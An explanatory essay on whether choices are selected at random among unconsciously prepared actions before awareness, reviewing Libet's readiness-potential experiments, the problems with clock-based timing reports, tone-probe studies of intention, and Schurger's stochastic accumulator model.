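# Random Selection Among Unconscious Candidate Actions and Free Will

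## What the unconscious-selection hypothesis claims

The unconscious-selection hypothesis is an account of how a person comes to do one thing rather than another. Suppose someone asks a woman to name any city, and after a second or so she says "Osaka". It probably seems to her that she thought of Osaka and then decided to say it. According to the hypothesis, her brain had unconsciously prepared several names, perhaps Osaka, Lisbon and Nairobi. She had no reason to prefer one, and a random event among her neurons caused Osaka to be selected. She became aware of the name only afterwards, so what felt to her like choosing was closer to discovering a selection that had already been made.

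Each name she might have said is a candidate action, a possible action that the brain represents but has not yet committed to. The selection is the event that tipped the balance, after which she will say "Osaka" unless something stops her. A veto is the stopping of an action once its preparation has begun. Naming a city is an arbitrary choice, one between options that the person has no reason to rank. In a deliberate choice, such as whether to take a job abroad, the differences matter to her, and she weighs them. Writers who accept some part of the hypothesis for arbitrary choices disagree about how far it applies to deliberate ones.

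### Three claims that can come apart

The story about Osaka contains three claims. The *formation claim* is that several candidate actions form outside awareness. The *chance claim* is that a random physical process determines which one the person carries out. The *order claim* is that the selection is complete before the person is aware of it. Evidence for one claim need not be evidence for the others, which is easiest to see by changing the story so that only one of them is still true.

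Suppose the three names form unconsciously but all of them then come to mind. The woman remembers that her questioner has just been to Lisbon, thinks the answer will please him, and says "Lisbon". Here the formation claim is true and the other two are false, because she chose for a reason and was aware of choosing. Several philosophers and scientists have proposed models of free will with roughly this structure. *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* traces these "two-stage" models back to William James: one stage generates options and another decides which of them to act on. When these models include chance, they place it in the generating stage. Chance might then explain why Nairobi came to mind, but not why she chose "Lisbon", and the chance claim is about that choice.

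The philosopher Robert Kane's "torn decision" involves chance but not the other parts of the hypothesis. The Information Philosopher's *Where, and When, is Randomness Located?*, a page on a website about the free-will debate, describes an agent who has excellent reasons for each of several possible actions and chooses one through true quantum randomness. She knows what her options are, and nothing in the case requires the outcome to be fixed before she notices it.

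The order claim can also be true on its own. *Free Will, Determinism, and Epiphenomenalism* illustrates how slow consciousness can be with a driver who yanks the steering wheel because someone has stepped in front of her car, and only afterwards becomes aware that she did. There may have been only one candidate action, and the pedestrian's stepping out determined what she did.

The claims about formation and order can also hold when chance plays almost no role. In *Consciousness As Entropy Reduction (Short Version)*, Chen and Sanders (2025) propose a mathematical model in which many subconscious "scenarios", which may be readings of a picture or possible actions, compete until one becomes conscious. Each scenario has a probability, and the model shifts these probabilities to reduce their entropy, a measure of how spread out they are, until one scenario has probability 1. In the simplest case,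 there are two scenarios with probabilities *a* and *b*, and *a* changes in proportion to log(*a*/*b*). This is positive whenever *a* is larger than *b*, so a scenario that starts even slightly ahead always wins. Random noise affects the outcome only in an exact tie.

### Awareness, noise and averages

The order claim depends on what "aware" means. Conscious access is the point at which information becomes available for report, reasoning and the control of action. Felt experience is what it is like to have a sensation or a thought, such as how red looks, as opposed to the ability to say that something is red. Some theorists firmly separate the two. For example, *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* (Blum and Blum, 2022) describes a model of a conscious machine and defines "conscious awareness" as the moment when all the machine's processors receive the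 same piece of information. In this model, the "feeling of consciousness" arises after the processors have received and acted on that information.

An experimenter can ask people when they first noticed an intention, but it is much harder to find out whether they felt something before they could report it. The order claim is therefore best taken as a claim about access, which leaves open whether a person in some sense felt a choice before she could report it.

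Neural noise is variation in brain activity that does not reflect the stimulus or the task. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and even a neuron with a steady average rate fires at almost random moments. *Neural Computations Underlying Phenomenal Consciousness* attributes this to the waking cortex keeping neurons so close to their firing threshold that a little extra input can make them fire immediately. Some of the variation comes from ion channels, the pores through which charged particles cross a cell's membrane. According to the same paper, noise makes a decision probabilistic when the odds are close to even, which is one reason arbitrary choices figure so heavily in the discussion. Noise that no experimenter can predict might still be fully determined by its causes, and whether it is remains a question for physics as much as for neuroscience.

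Much of the evidence about timing comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp. The signal before a single voluntary movement is faint compared with everything else the electrodes pick up, so researchers record many movements, line the recordings up on the moment of movement and average them. The result is the readiness potential (RP), a slow negative drift in voltage that precedes self-initiated movement. In Libet (1999), for example, each RP trace is an average of 40 trials. Averaging removes activity that has no fixed relation to the movement, but it can also produce a shape that no single recording has. If the voltage dropped abruptly on every trial, but at a different moment each time, the average would still slope down gently. The start of the slope is therefore a poor guide to what happened on any one trial.

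### Free will as control and as the ability to do otherwise

Determinism is the view that earlier events, together with the laws of nature, fix every later event. *Scratching the structure of moral agency* presents the determinist as someone who also thinks that free will is absent or an illusion. That conclusion also requires incompatibilism, the view that free will cannot exist if determinism is true. Compatibilists reject incompatibilism and hold that a choice determined by earlier events can still be free if it came about in the right way, for example through the person's own reasons and without coercion.

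Libertarians about free will (not the political kind) are incompatibilists who believe that people have free will, and hence that some choices are undetermined. *why there are no good arguments for determinism* defines libertarianism as the view that some of a person's decisions are undetermined and "appropriately non-random", and that the indeterminacy generates the non-randomness. "Non-random" mainly means that the agent is involved, for instance by controlling which option is chosen or being the author of the decision. A random event in the brain could therefore give libertarians the indeterminacy they want, but they would still have to explain how the agent is involved.

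These positions draw on two ideas of free will. One is the ability to do otherwise. The woman said "Osaka", but she could have said "Lisbon". The other is control over action, meaning that she said it because of something about her, such as what she wanted or judged best. A person's limbs might have moved differently during an epileptic seizure, but *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* points out that nobody would hold her responsible for harm caused by random convulsions. Someone who signs a petition after thinking it through seems to be in control, even if a person with her reasons and her brain was always going to sign. Many researchers have also required consciousness. *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes an older line of research that took conscious initiation and control of the action to be the first requirement of free will.

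### Who holds which claim

Researchers usually defend the three claims separately. The order claim comes mainly from the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet, who compared the start of the RP with when people said they first felt an urge to move. In a sentence quoted in *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism*, Libet wrote that the brain "'decides' to initiate or, at least, prepare to initiate" certain actions before the person has any reportable awareness of the decision. *Free will beyond confusion* stresses that, for Libet, the RP marked only the initiation of a movement, which the person might still not carry out.

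Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012) introduced chance in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, which explains the RP by random fluctuations that drift up to a threshold and set off a movement. Their subjects had only one movement to make, so in this model noise largely determines when a person moves, but not which movement she makes. Moutard, Dehaene and Malach (2015), in *Spontaneous Fluctuations and Non-linear Ignitions*, extend the idea to free recall and stray thoughts, and link the threshold to awareness. The two papers differ on the order claim. The 2012 paper separates the "neural decision to move now" from the conscious decision and leaves the role of the conscious decision open. In the 2015 paper, crossing the threshold produces awareness and the movement together.

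| | Formation claim | Chance claim | Order claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libet | Partly: unconscious initiatives "bubble up", though his subjects had one movement to make | Not part of his account | Yes for the start of an action, with a conscious veto still possible |
| Schurger and colleagues | Not addressed | Partly: noise largely settles when a given movement happens | Left open |
| Moutard and colleagues | Partly: activity builds up outside awareness, but not as a set of rival actions | Partly: noise can trigger an action or a thought | No: awareness arrives as the threshold is crossed |
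| Blum and Blum | Yes, in a model machine, for pieces of information of any kind | Yes, with weighted odds, though pseudo-random numbers would do | Yes: awareness follows the selection by one tick of the machine's clock |

The Blums' competition selects what the machine will become aware of, which may have nothing to do with acting, and they say they are not modelling the brain. Their row therefore looks closer to the whole hypothesis than their model is.

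Two accounts of human choice also come close to combining the three claims. Rolls (2012), in *Willed action, free will, and the stochastic neurodynamics of decision-making*, describes a simulated network in which two groups of neurons, each representing one decision, compete. When the inputs favoured neither group, each won about half the time, and random spiking determined which. The firing before the inputs arrived predicted the winner on more than 68% of trials. Rolls then distinguishes a reasoning system in the brain from older, implicit systems that work by reward and habit. He argues that if an implicit system takes the decision, the conscious system can only make up a story about it or comment on it, and so "inevitably the conscious account follows the decision". When a person reasons in several steps, as in planning or mental arithmetic, he expects the decision and the conscious report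 of it to occur much closer together. His account is therefore close to the full hypothesis for choices people make without reasoning through them.

The main example in *A Deterministic Model of Free Will* (Palmer, 2025), by the physicist Tim Palmer, involves a more important decision. Someone has been offered a job overseas and, on thinking it over repeatedly, leans towards accepting about 40% of the time. When the phone rings and she has to answer, her past thinking sets the probability of "yes" at about 0.4, and noise in the brain determines which answer she gives. The result, in Palmer's words, "is communicated to our conscious thought some hundreds of milliseconds later". This clearly states the order claim and something very like the chance claim, though Palmer calls the noise "deterministic but completely unpredictable" because he traces it to information from scales far smaller than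 an atom. The example barely involves the formation claim, because she has known both options for days and Palmer thinks the odds are set partly consciously.

### What is at stake

*Free Will, Determinism, and Epiphenomenalism* distinguishes two kinds of doubt about free will. Backward-looking doubts concern what caused the choice, while forward-looking doubts concern whether consciousness has any effect on what the person does (epiphenomenalism is the view that it has none). The hypothesis raises a doubt of each kind, each from a different claim.

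The backward-looking doubt comes from the chance claim. If a random event determined the choice of Osaka, it is hard to see in what sense the woman made that choice. Palmer quotes the writer Sam Harris, who imagines that a random release of neurotransmitters led him to have a second cup of coffee and asks, "How would neurological ambushes of this kind make me free?" Palmer replies that Harris has picked a case where the person does not care either way. In Palmer's model, someone who really wants the coffee has already shifted the odds of having it to about nine in ten.

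The order claim would raise the forward-looking doubt even if chance played no part. Suppose the woman's fondness for Japan had determined the selection of Osaka before she was aware of the choice. The choice would reflect what she is like, but her awareness would have come too late to help make it. Libet concluded that when an action begins unconsciously, "conscious free will is not doing it". A few writers accept that awareness comes late and do not see this as a problem. *How Free Will Could Will* (2012) treats the free act itself as an unconscious quantum event, followed by the conscious decision, and infers that the self is more complex than people had imagined.

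How much the hypothesis matters depends on which choices it covers. Few people would be troubled to learn that when they picked a city, the choice was made at random before they became aware of it. Libet studied simple movements such as flicks of the wrist, but he thought his results might hold for "all consciously intended acts", which would include accepting or turning down a job.

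## The readiness potential and the reported time of intention

When someone moves a finger whenever she likes, an experimenter has no event to align her EEG with until she moves. In 1964 Hans Helmut Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke therefore recorded the EEG and the muscle's electrical activity on tape, played the tape backwards from the start of each movement, and averaged the recordings. Deecke calls this method "reverse averaging" in *Experiments Into Readiness for Action*. The averages showed a drift that began up to a second or more before the muscle became active. Kornhuber and Deecke (1965) named it the *Bereitschaftspotential*, or readiness potential, in *Hirnpotentialänderungen bei Willkürbewegungen und passiven Bewegungen des Menschen*.

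A second is a long time to prepare such a small movement. Libet doubted that the conscious wish to move came that early, so he looked for a way to time it.

### Libet's experiment

Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act in Relation to Onset of Cerebral Activity*, recruited six right-handed college students, one of whose recordings were too poor to be much use. Each student sat in a lounge chair and looked at the centre of a small round screen about two metres away. A spot of light circled the edge of the screen like the second hand of a clock, but took 2.56 seconds to go round instead of 60. The rim was marked with the usual clock numbers, so each "second" on the dial lasted about 43 milliseconds (ms).

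After a get-ready tone, the student relaxed and the spot began to move. She let it complete one revolution and then, whenever she felt like it, quickly flexed the fingers or wrist of her right hand. In most sessions the experimenters also asked her to let the urge come by itself, without planning when to act. Electrodes on her forearm detected the first muscle activity, which the experimenters counted as time zero. Within a few seconds she reported where the spot had been when she first became aware of wanting to move. The W time is this reported time of the intention or urge.

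On each trial, a computer stored the 1.4 seconds of EEG before the muscle activity. It averaged these recordings over 40 trials, aligned at time zero, and the researchers compared the start of the resulting RP with the mean of the 40 W reports.

Other series tested the reports themselves. In one kind, the students reported when they became aware of actually moving (the M time). In another, they stayed still and reported when they felt a faint pulse, which the experimenters delivered to the back of the hand at unpredictable moments. The experimenters knew when each pulse had arrived, so they could measure the error in a student's clock readings. The students placed the pulse about 50 ms too early on average.

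When the students reported no planning, the RP began about 550 ms before the movement, and W came about 200 ms before it. Subtracting the 50 ms error moves W to about 150 ms before the movement. The average gap between the start of the RP and the uncorrected W was about 350 ms, and the smallest in any series was about 150 ms. In some series the students said they had loosely planned a few of the 40 movements a second or so ahead. In those series the RP began about 1,050 ms before the movement, but W stayed near 200 ms. *Volition and the Brain*, a later commentary on the experiment, gives an overall mean of 635 ms for the start of the RP and a range from 225 to 1,200 ms, so the start varied considerably around the familiar figure of 550 ms. Libet later wrote that the RP began before W in all nine subjects he had studied, but the 1983 paper is based on five.

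Three of the five students also said that a few of their voluntary movements had surprised them because they had not noticed any urge beforehand. Libet and colleagues took this as a sign that the students were not inventing urges to please the experimenters. It also means that some of these movements may have had no conscious intention to time.

### From the timing to the conclusion

Libet's reasoning from these numbers runs as follows.

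1. The RP begins about 550 ms before the movement.
2. The person first becomes aware of an intention to move about 200 ms before the movement.
3. The brain initiates the movement, or decides on it, when the RP begins. (The data do not supply this step.)
4. So the brain initiates the movement about 350 ms before the person is aware of intending it.
5. A cause cannot come after its effect, so the conscious intention did not initiate the movement.

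Steps 1 and 2 report measurements, and step 4 follows if step 3 is true. But the electrodes recorded only a drift in voltage, and all the experiment's measurements fit two accounts of when the brain commits to the movement. On an early-decision account, it commits near the start of the drift, as step 3 requires. On a late-decision account, it commits only shortly before the muscle becomes active, and the earlier drift is something else, perhaps general readiness or the random fluctuations that Schurger and colleagues proposed.

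Libet's recordings could not show which interpretation was right, because the computer kept EEG only when the muscle fired. If the same drift often occurs and then fades without movement, the equipment would have discarded those cases, and the RP would still have looked like the first stage of an action. Libet noted that when a student felt an urge and suppressed it, there was no muscle signal and so no recording.

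The series with planning are also awkward for step 3. A little planning moved the start of the RP back by half a second and left W where it was. Libet drew the lesson that the final intention to "act now" has the same timing whether or not a person has planned. But if the start of the RP were the decision to act now, it is odd that loose planning should shift it so much. An RP that partly reflects expecting to move soon would explain the shift more easily. (Averaging could also account for some of it, if a handful of planned movements started the slope early.)

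Even someone who grants step 3 learns nothing here about how people select one option from several, which takes a different kind of experiment.

### How well the clock measures an intention

Step 2 depends on people being able to time a mental event to within a fraction of a second. People doubted such judgements long before Libet. Han, Steinborn and Cao (2026) review research with the clock in *Decoding time from space*. They recount how David Kinnebrook, an assistant at the Greenwich observatory, lost his job in 1796 because his timings of stars crossing a line in the telescope did not match the Astronomer Royal's. The astronomer Friedrich Bessel later showed that observers differ in this way however well they are trained. The psychologist Wilhelm Wundt studied the problem in an experiment with a moving pointer, which Libet adapted a century later.

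Han and colleagues write the reported time as

*t*′ = *t* + ε₁ + ε₂

where *t* is when the event really happened, ε₁ is the delay before the person becomes conscious of it, and ε₂ is the net effect of every bias in locating the pointer. The delay is always positive, but the bias can go either way. People tend to remember a moving object as further along its path than it was, for instance, which makes a report too late. With a sound or a pulse on the skin, the experimenter knows *t* and can work out the total error. With an intention nobody knows *t*. Libet's 50 ms correction borrows the total error from the skin pulse, and so it assumes that an urge takes as long to reach consciousness as a touch does. There is not much reason to believe this. In one experiment that Han and colleagues describe, people placed touches later on the clock than sounds or flashes, so the error is not even the same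 for all the senses.

The errors are also large. When Miller and colleagues asked people to time a sound, the average error ranged from 40 ms too early for one person to 33 ms too late for another, and a single person's reports had a standard deviation of about 111 ms from trial to trial. Averaging over 40 trials reduces the uncertainty from this variation to about 18 ms, close to the 20 ms "reliability" that Libet reported for his groups of 40. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that every trial shares, and group averages for timing a sound range from 166 ms too early in one study to 95 ms too late in another. Errors of that size could eliminate the smallest gap Libet found, though probably not the typical one.

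Intentions seem to be harder to time than sounds. In the same work by Miller and colleagues, people placed 10–15% of their decisions after the keypress that the decision was supposed to have produced. *Manipulations of Libet clock parameters affect intention timing awareness* reports that the clock's design also affects W, which moved closer to the keypress when the pointer went faster or the dial had fewer markings. The length of the pointer and the size of the dial made no difference.

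Another difficulty is that people report the time of their intention after they have moved, so anything that happens in between may affect the report. When a keypress produces a tone a quarter of a second later, people report having pressed the key later than they do when no tone follows. Later events may also affect reports of intention. Lau and colleagues (2007) tried to shift the experienced onset of an intention by intervening after the action, and Banks and Isham (2009) concluded that people infer the moment of decision instead of perceiving it. If moving makes people report an intention as closer to the movement than it was, they become aware of intending to move earlier than W suggests, and the gap that Libet measured is too wide.

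Experience with the task can also change the result. *A meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments* (Braun, Wessler and Friese, 2021) describes two studies in which one group reported M times first and W times afterwards, while another group did the reverse. Only the people who started with M put their intention clearly before their awareness of moving, as Libet's students did. Those who started with W reported both at about the same time before the movement. Perhaps people need to contrast intention with awareness of moving to learn what the experimenter means by an intention, in which case W partly measures what they have learned.

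Braun and colleagues pooled the available experiments and found a sequence largely like Libet's. But only six studies compared the start of the brain activity with the reported intention, which is the comparison his argument depends on, and the pooled estimate was very uncertain. Some experiments with other brain signals gave different results from Libet's. Trevena and Miller (2002) found that the lateralized readiness potential, a difference in activity between the two sides of the brain that appears as a particular hand prepares to move, began after the reported intention.

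A recent experiment with a large group shows how much W can vary between laboratories. *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action* (Shum, Galang and Brass, 2025) tested whether feedback from the hand helps to trigger a movement that has no external prompt. Other researchers had found that people press a key more often while breathing out, so signals from the body might play some part. In two conditions, 78 people held a hand and forearm in water at 10 °C for 20 seconds before a block of 20 trials with Libet's clock. They cooled either the right hand, which would press the key, or the left hand, which would not. In a third condition, they put the right hand in comfortably warm water. If the movement depended on enough feedback from the hand building up, numbing the right hand should have delayed both the intention and the keypress.

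Cooling the hand delayed neither the keypress nor the reported time of intention (W). People waited about 4.5 seconds in every condition, and mean W was 76 ms before the keypress after cooling the right hand, 67 ms after cooling the left and 77 ms after warm water. The Bayes factor for W was about 17 in favor of no effect, meaning the results were about 17 times more probable if the water had no effect than if it had one. That is good evidence against an effect of this treatment, but a colder bath might have one, and the authors suggest that pain could have sped people up while numbness slowed them down.

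The size of W is the more useful finding for the order claim. Libet's students reported their intention about 200 ms before the movement, and Haggard and Eimer (1999) found about 350 ms. Shum and colleagues found only about 70 ms, even though their participants first practised reporting the movement so that they would not confuse it with the intention. Libet's students reported even their awareness of *moving* earlier than that, about 85 ms before the movement. Because a key goes down slightly after the muscle becomes active, the reported intentions in the 2025 experiment were even closer to the start of the movement than the figures suggest. W seems to vary between laboratories but stay steady within each one. A small W still places the RP well before the reported intention, so it does not support the idea that the intention comes first, but it makes it hard to treat 200 ms as the time at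 which people become aware of what they are about to do.

### Asking people before they move

Some researchers interrupt people instead of using a clock. A tone sounds at an unpredictable moment, and the person indicates whether she was already preparing to move. She does not have to note the position of a moving spot, and a completed movement cannot influence her answer.

Matsuhashi and Hallett (2008) introduced the method. They told people to cancel a movement if they were already preparing one when the tone sounded, and otherwise to ignore the tone. Cancellations left a dip in the distribution of tones before movements, whose position gave an estimate of when people could first tell that they were preparing to move. This estimate was about 1.4 seconds before the movement, far earlier than W and earlier than the RP in Libet's spontaneous series.

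Two later experiments seemed to tie this early awareness to the RP. Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues (2019) found an RP-like drift before the tone when people indicated that they had been preparing, but not when they indicated that they hadn't. Schultze-Kraft and colleagues (2020) used a computer to monitor for the RP in real time and trigger the question based on whether it was present. People were more likely to report an intention when the computer had detected an RP. The early RP might therefore be something people don't notice until asked, rather than something unconscious.

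Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, suspected that the link came instead from trials in which people were too far into a movement to stop. In the 2019 experiment, people who were already preparing to move when the tone sounded were supposed to move at once. Someone who pressed the key after the tone might therefore have been reporting her preparation or simply unable to stop. The EEG before an unstoppable movement should contain a full RP whatever she was aware of, because she was about to move anyway.

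To separate the two, Gavenas and colleagues told 24 participants to stop whenever they heard a tone. In each trial, participants waited roughly three seconds and then pressed the spacebar with their right hand whenever they felt like it, without planning or counting. The tone sounded at a random time, unless they had already moved. A second after the tone, they answered an on-screen question about whether they had been preparing to move when it sounded, choosing "yes", "no" or "unsure" with their left hand. The researchers classed trials with a press within 200 ms of the tone as failures to stop, since earlier work had found that people can no longer cancel a movement in its last 200 ms. Each participant completed 160 to 200 trials.

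On average, participants answered "yes" to about 27% of the tones, "no" to 40% and "unsure" to 9%, and failed to stop after the other 24%. The answers do not look like guesses, because people were seldom unsure and said "yes" more often the later the tone came, as would be expected if they were getting closer to moving.

For the EEG analysis the researchers left out four people who showed no visible RP even before ordinary movements. In the other 20, a clear RP preceded both ordinary movements and failures to stop. The EEG in the last 250 ms before the tone did not differ between "yes" and "no" trials, and the Bayes factor made the data about 11 times more probable if there was no difference. (The paper prints a p value of 0.004 for this comparison, but that cannot be right for a t statistic of 0.874. A separate test of how steeply the voltage was falling also found no difference, with a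 p value of 0.94.)

The researchers then put the failures to stop back in with the "yes" trials, and a drift resembling the RP reappeared. Participants averaged about 16 failures to stop and 20 "yes" trials, so more than two in five trials in the combined group were movements already under way. Mixing these trials convincingly explains the 2019 result, and this explanation gained some support before Gavenas and colleagues published. In a new experiment in 2023, Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues had people answer with the other hand and no longer found a difference in the RP either.

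The 2020 result needs a separate explanation because a computer chose when to ask in that study. Gavenas and colleagues point out that such programs detect upcoming movements late. One typical system detected them about 0.6 seconds in advance, whereas the RP in their kind of task begins more than 1.5 seconds before movement. The computer had probably detected the last part of the RP, so a link between that part and awareness would tell us little about the beginning.

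The experiment provides stronger evidence that "yes" and "no" trials were alike than that "yes" trials lacked an RP. Twenty "yes" trials per person is not many for a signal as faint as the RP, and the voltage before "yes" trials also did not differ reliably from the voltage before failures to stop (the Bayes factor was only about 1.6).

If the RP did not distinguish the answers, people must have relied on something else. The researchers simulated 10,000 trials in which an unconscious decision starts a steady rise towards movement and people say "yes" whenever the tone comes after that decision. The simulated "yes" trials showed a growing drift before the tone, but the real ones did not. A simulation based on random fluctuations fitted better, but only if the answer depended on whether activity rose or fell in the 200 ms after the tone. Any signal unrelated to the RP would fit equally well,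 and the researchers think this explanation is more likely. Their main candidate is the low beta rhythm, a brain wave of 12–20 cycles per second that weakens over the motor cortex before a movement. It was weaker before "yes" answers than before "no" answers, though the Bayes factor for that difference was inconclusive.

### Intending to type a word

A newer study suggests the opposite. In *Action fluency and conscious intention*, Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026) thought that pressing a key for no reason was a poor example of voluntary action, so they gave people a category, such as animals, and had them type as many members of it as they could in a minute. Sometimes a tone sounded between words and a question appeared: "Were you about to type your next word?" People who answered "yes" then typed the word they had in mind. The analysis included 23 people in the first experiment and 28 in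 the second, which included EEG.

The tone prevented the next word from arriving on time, so the researchers used each person's usual pace to estimate when it would have come. The chance of a "yes" rose as that moment approached, passing 50% about 1.1 seconds before it in the first experiment and 1.3 seconds before it in the second. These figures are rough. The 95% interval for the first was 0.4 to 1.8 seconds, and correcting for bias in the method shifted both estimates to about 1.8 seconds before the expected word.

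In the second experiment, an RP-like drift was stronger in the last second before the tone when people answered "yes" than when they answered "no". There was also modest evidence that the brain had begun preparing to move the hand that would type the first letter. Huang and colleagues conclude that people can partly detect the brain's preparation for an action before they act, which would mean that the feeling of intention is not merely constructed afterwards.

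Failures to stop could have affected these results too. The researchers discarded answers other than "yes" or "no", many of which seem to have been words that people could not hold back, and they argue that the remaining tones mostly came more than 600 ms before the likely movement. But the discarded answers made up only 2.4% of the total in the second experiment. The participants also received no strict instruction to stop like the one Gavenas and colleagues used, so some "yes" answers may still have come from people whose fingers were about to move.

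The bigger difficulty is that people who said "yes" had usually found a word, while those who said "no" were often still looking for one. The extra activity could therefore reflect finding the word rather than preparing to type it, and the authors accept that they cannot fully separate the two. This explanation is more plausible because the activity was strongest further forward on the head than an ordinary RP. The activity was also larger than the RP before words that no tone had interrupted, although measuring an RP at random moments should make its average smaller. The two experiments may therefore not contradict each other. People typing had a particular word in mind, which is probably much easier to notice than the timing of a movement, which was all that people pressing a spacebar had to be aware of.

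### What "before awareness" can mean

Matsuhashi and Hallett proposed a model that could reconcile the results of the clock and tone methods. In their model, preparation first reaches a level at which a person will recognise an intention if asked, and later a higher level at which she notices it unprompted. W would mark the later point. A brain event 500 ms before a movement could then occur after the person could have reported her intention if asked, but before she noticed it unprompted.

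The difference matters if the order claim is about conscious access, which requires only that a person *could* report the intention. If a person could have reported her intention a second before moving, the RP in Libet's spontaneous series began after access. His result would then concern when people notice an intention and would not support the order claim.

That argument relies on taking the answers to the tone at face value, but Gavenas and colleagues give reasons not to. If people take 300 ms to check whether they are preparing, the method will date the intention 300 ms too early. The question may also cause the awareness it is supposed to detect. People reach for a doorknob without thinking about their intention to open the door, but they can easily report it if asked. Before they are asked, the intention may guide the hand without their being aware of it in any ordinary sense.

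"Before awareness" has at least two meanings. If it means before the moment people later identify as their first urge, the RP usually begins before awareness, although the reported moment varies with the laboratory and the clock used. If it means before people could have reported an intention, the experiments with tones are the closest test so far, and their results conflict on whether the RP is related to that ability. Under either meaning, the earlier event is the start of a drift in voltage. The order claim requires the selection itself to come first, so supporting it would mean showing that the person was already going to move when the drift began.

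## How random fluctuations can start a movement

The stochastic accumulator is a model of how random fluctuations could produce the drift that Libet recorded. Schurger and colleagues took it from research on perception, where psychologists suppose that a person judging which way a cloud of dots is moving adds up noisy evidence from her eyes until the total reaches a threshold. Someone in Libet's task has no such evidence, but they proposed that her brain uses the same mechanism, with its own background noise as part of the input.

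### A noisy quantity and a threshold

The model tracks one quantity, *x*, which represents how close the motor system is to launching the movement. It starts each trial at zero and changes in small steps:

Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + *c*ξ√Δ*t*

- Δ*x* is the change in *x* during one step, and Δ*t* is the length of the step (a thousandth of a second in the simulations).
- *I* is a constant push towards the threshold. It represents the mild pressure to move sooner or later that comes with the task, and later papers call it the "imperative".
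- *k* is the leak. The larger *x* is, the more of it drains away at each step.
- ξ is a random number, drawn afresh at each step from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
- *c* sets the size of the noise.

When *x* reaches a threshold, β, the model produces a movement and the trial ends. The noise term contains √Δ*t* because independent random steps partly cancel, so their combined spread grows with the square root of time.

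*Nonstationary Stochastic Dynamics Underlie Spontaneous Transitions between Active and Inactive Behavioral States* identifies the model as a biased Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which physicists use for a particle that jitters while something like a spring pulls it back to a resting point. Over a long run without a threshold, the process has a mean of *I*/*k* and a standard deviation of *c*/√(2*k*). With *I* = 0.1, *k* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1, the mean is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.1/√1 = 0.1.

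With a threshold of 0.3 and no noise, *x* would climb towards 0.2 and never reach the threshold. With noise, *x* fluctuates around 0.2 and crosses the threshold if it rises only one standard deviation above that level. Starting from zero, *x* takes about seven seconds on average to cross for the first time, but it can take much less or much more. People in this kind of experiment typically wait between 5 and 20 seconds.

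### Why the average slopes

Suppose an experimenter could record *x* on 1,000 trials, align the recordings at the moment of crossing and average them, as Kornhuber and Deecke did with their tapes. At the crossing, *x* is 0.3 on every trial. A tenth of a second earlier, it must have been just below 0.3 on nearly all of them, because the noise seldom moves *x* by more than about 0.06 in that time. A second before the crossing, the trials are spread over a much wider range and their average is lower. Several seconds before, knowing when *x* would cross barely helps to estimate its value, because the leak removes 63% of any departure from the resting level within two seconds and 86% within four.

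The average is therefore nearly flat at first, then rises more and more steeply until it meets the threshold. Because the RP is a negative voltage, the average looks very much like an RP when turned upside down.

The brain need not have decided anything when this slope begins. In the model, the next value of *x* depends only on its current value and new noise. Suppose *x* reaches 0.2 on two trials, then crosses the threshold two seconds later on the first, but sinks back and crosses after ten seconds on the second. At 0.2, *x* had the same chance of crossing soon on both trials. The experimenter counts that point on the first trial as part of a ramp only because she already knows how the trial ended.

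Schurger and colleagues use "decision" only for the threshold crossing, which they place about 150 ms before the button press. They compare it to tipping the first domino in a row. The rest will fall unless someone quickly removes one, so a veto remains possible. The model is therefore a late-decision account, and it drops Libet's assumption that the start of the readiness potential is the brain's decision.

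### The fit, and an interrupting click

In the 2012 experiments, 16 people each first completed 50 trials of a version of Libet's task, pressing a button with the thumb. Schurger and colleagues held *c* at 0.1 and looked for the values of *I*, *k* and β that best reproduced how long people waited. The best fit was *I* = 0.11, *k* = 0.5 and β = 0.298, which put the resting level at 0.22, again somewhat below the threshold.

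They then used the same three values to predict the shape of the RP in the 14 people who had a visible one. From 3 seconds to 0.15 seconds before the press, the simulated average accounted for 96% of the variance in the real one. They left out the last 0.15 seconds because the motor cortex is probably carrying out the movement by then. The match is more impressive because they had not adjusted the model to the RP directly. Nearby values fitted the RP less well. In the model, longer average waits also go with more variable waits, and the participants showed the same relationship.

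Other details fit the model less well. A person's wait on one trial tended to resemble her wait on the trial before, whereas the model treats each trial as independent. People were also slightly more likely to press while the dot was in the lower half of the clock. Something other than fresh noise was therefore influencing when they moved, even though the experimenters had asked them to be as "spontaneous and capricious as possible".

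A good fit to an average is also fairly weak evidence, so the researchers looked for a prediction that would not follow from the traditional view. If *x* is always fluctuating, it should sometimes be close to the threshold even when a person is not about to move, and someone who has to respond at that moment should react faster. In 150 further trials, a click sometimes sounded at a random time, and participants had to press the button as soon as they heard it. The researchers compared the fastest third of these responses with the slowest third in 13 people.

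Over the half-second before the click, the voltage was more negative on trials where the response was going to be fast. Participants could not predict the click, so they could not have been preparing to respond to it. They might have been about to move anyway, so the researchers asked them to say "coincidence" whenever that happened and excluded those trials, about 4% of the total. A general readiness that builds up during a trial could also have explained the difference, but fast responses were no more common late in a trial than early in it.

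The click result is fairly good evidence that the state of the motor system varies before anyone has a reason to move, and that this variation affects reaction times. It is less direct evidence that the same variation triggers movements when no click sounds. Schurger and colleagues wrote that the RP could reflect spontaneous activity, but that their study did not prove that it does.

### Where slow fluctuations come from

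The 2012 model used white noise, in which each value is independent of the last, and leaky accumulation turned it into slower fluctuations. Noise in real brains already fluctuates slowly. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, notes that its power is greatest at low frequencies and falls roughly as 1/*f*^β, with β between 1 and 3 (this β is an exponent, not the threshold). High values therefore tend to follow high values. He gave the accumulator this kind of noise, which is closer to what electrodes record, but this does not explain what produces the noise.

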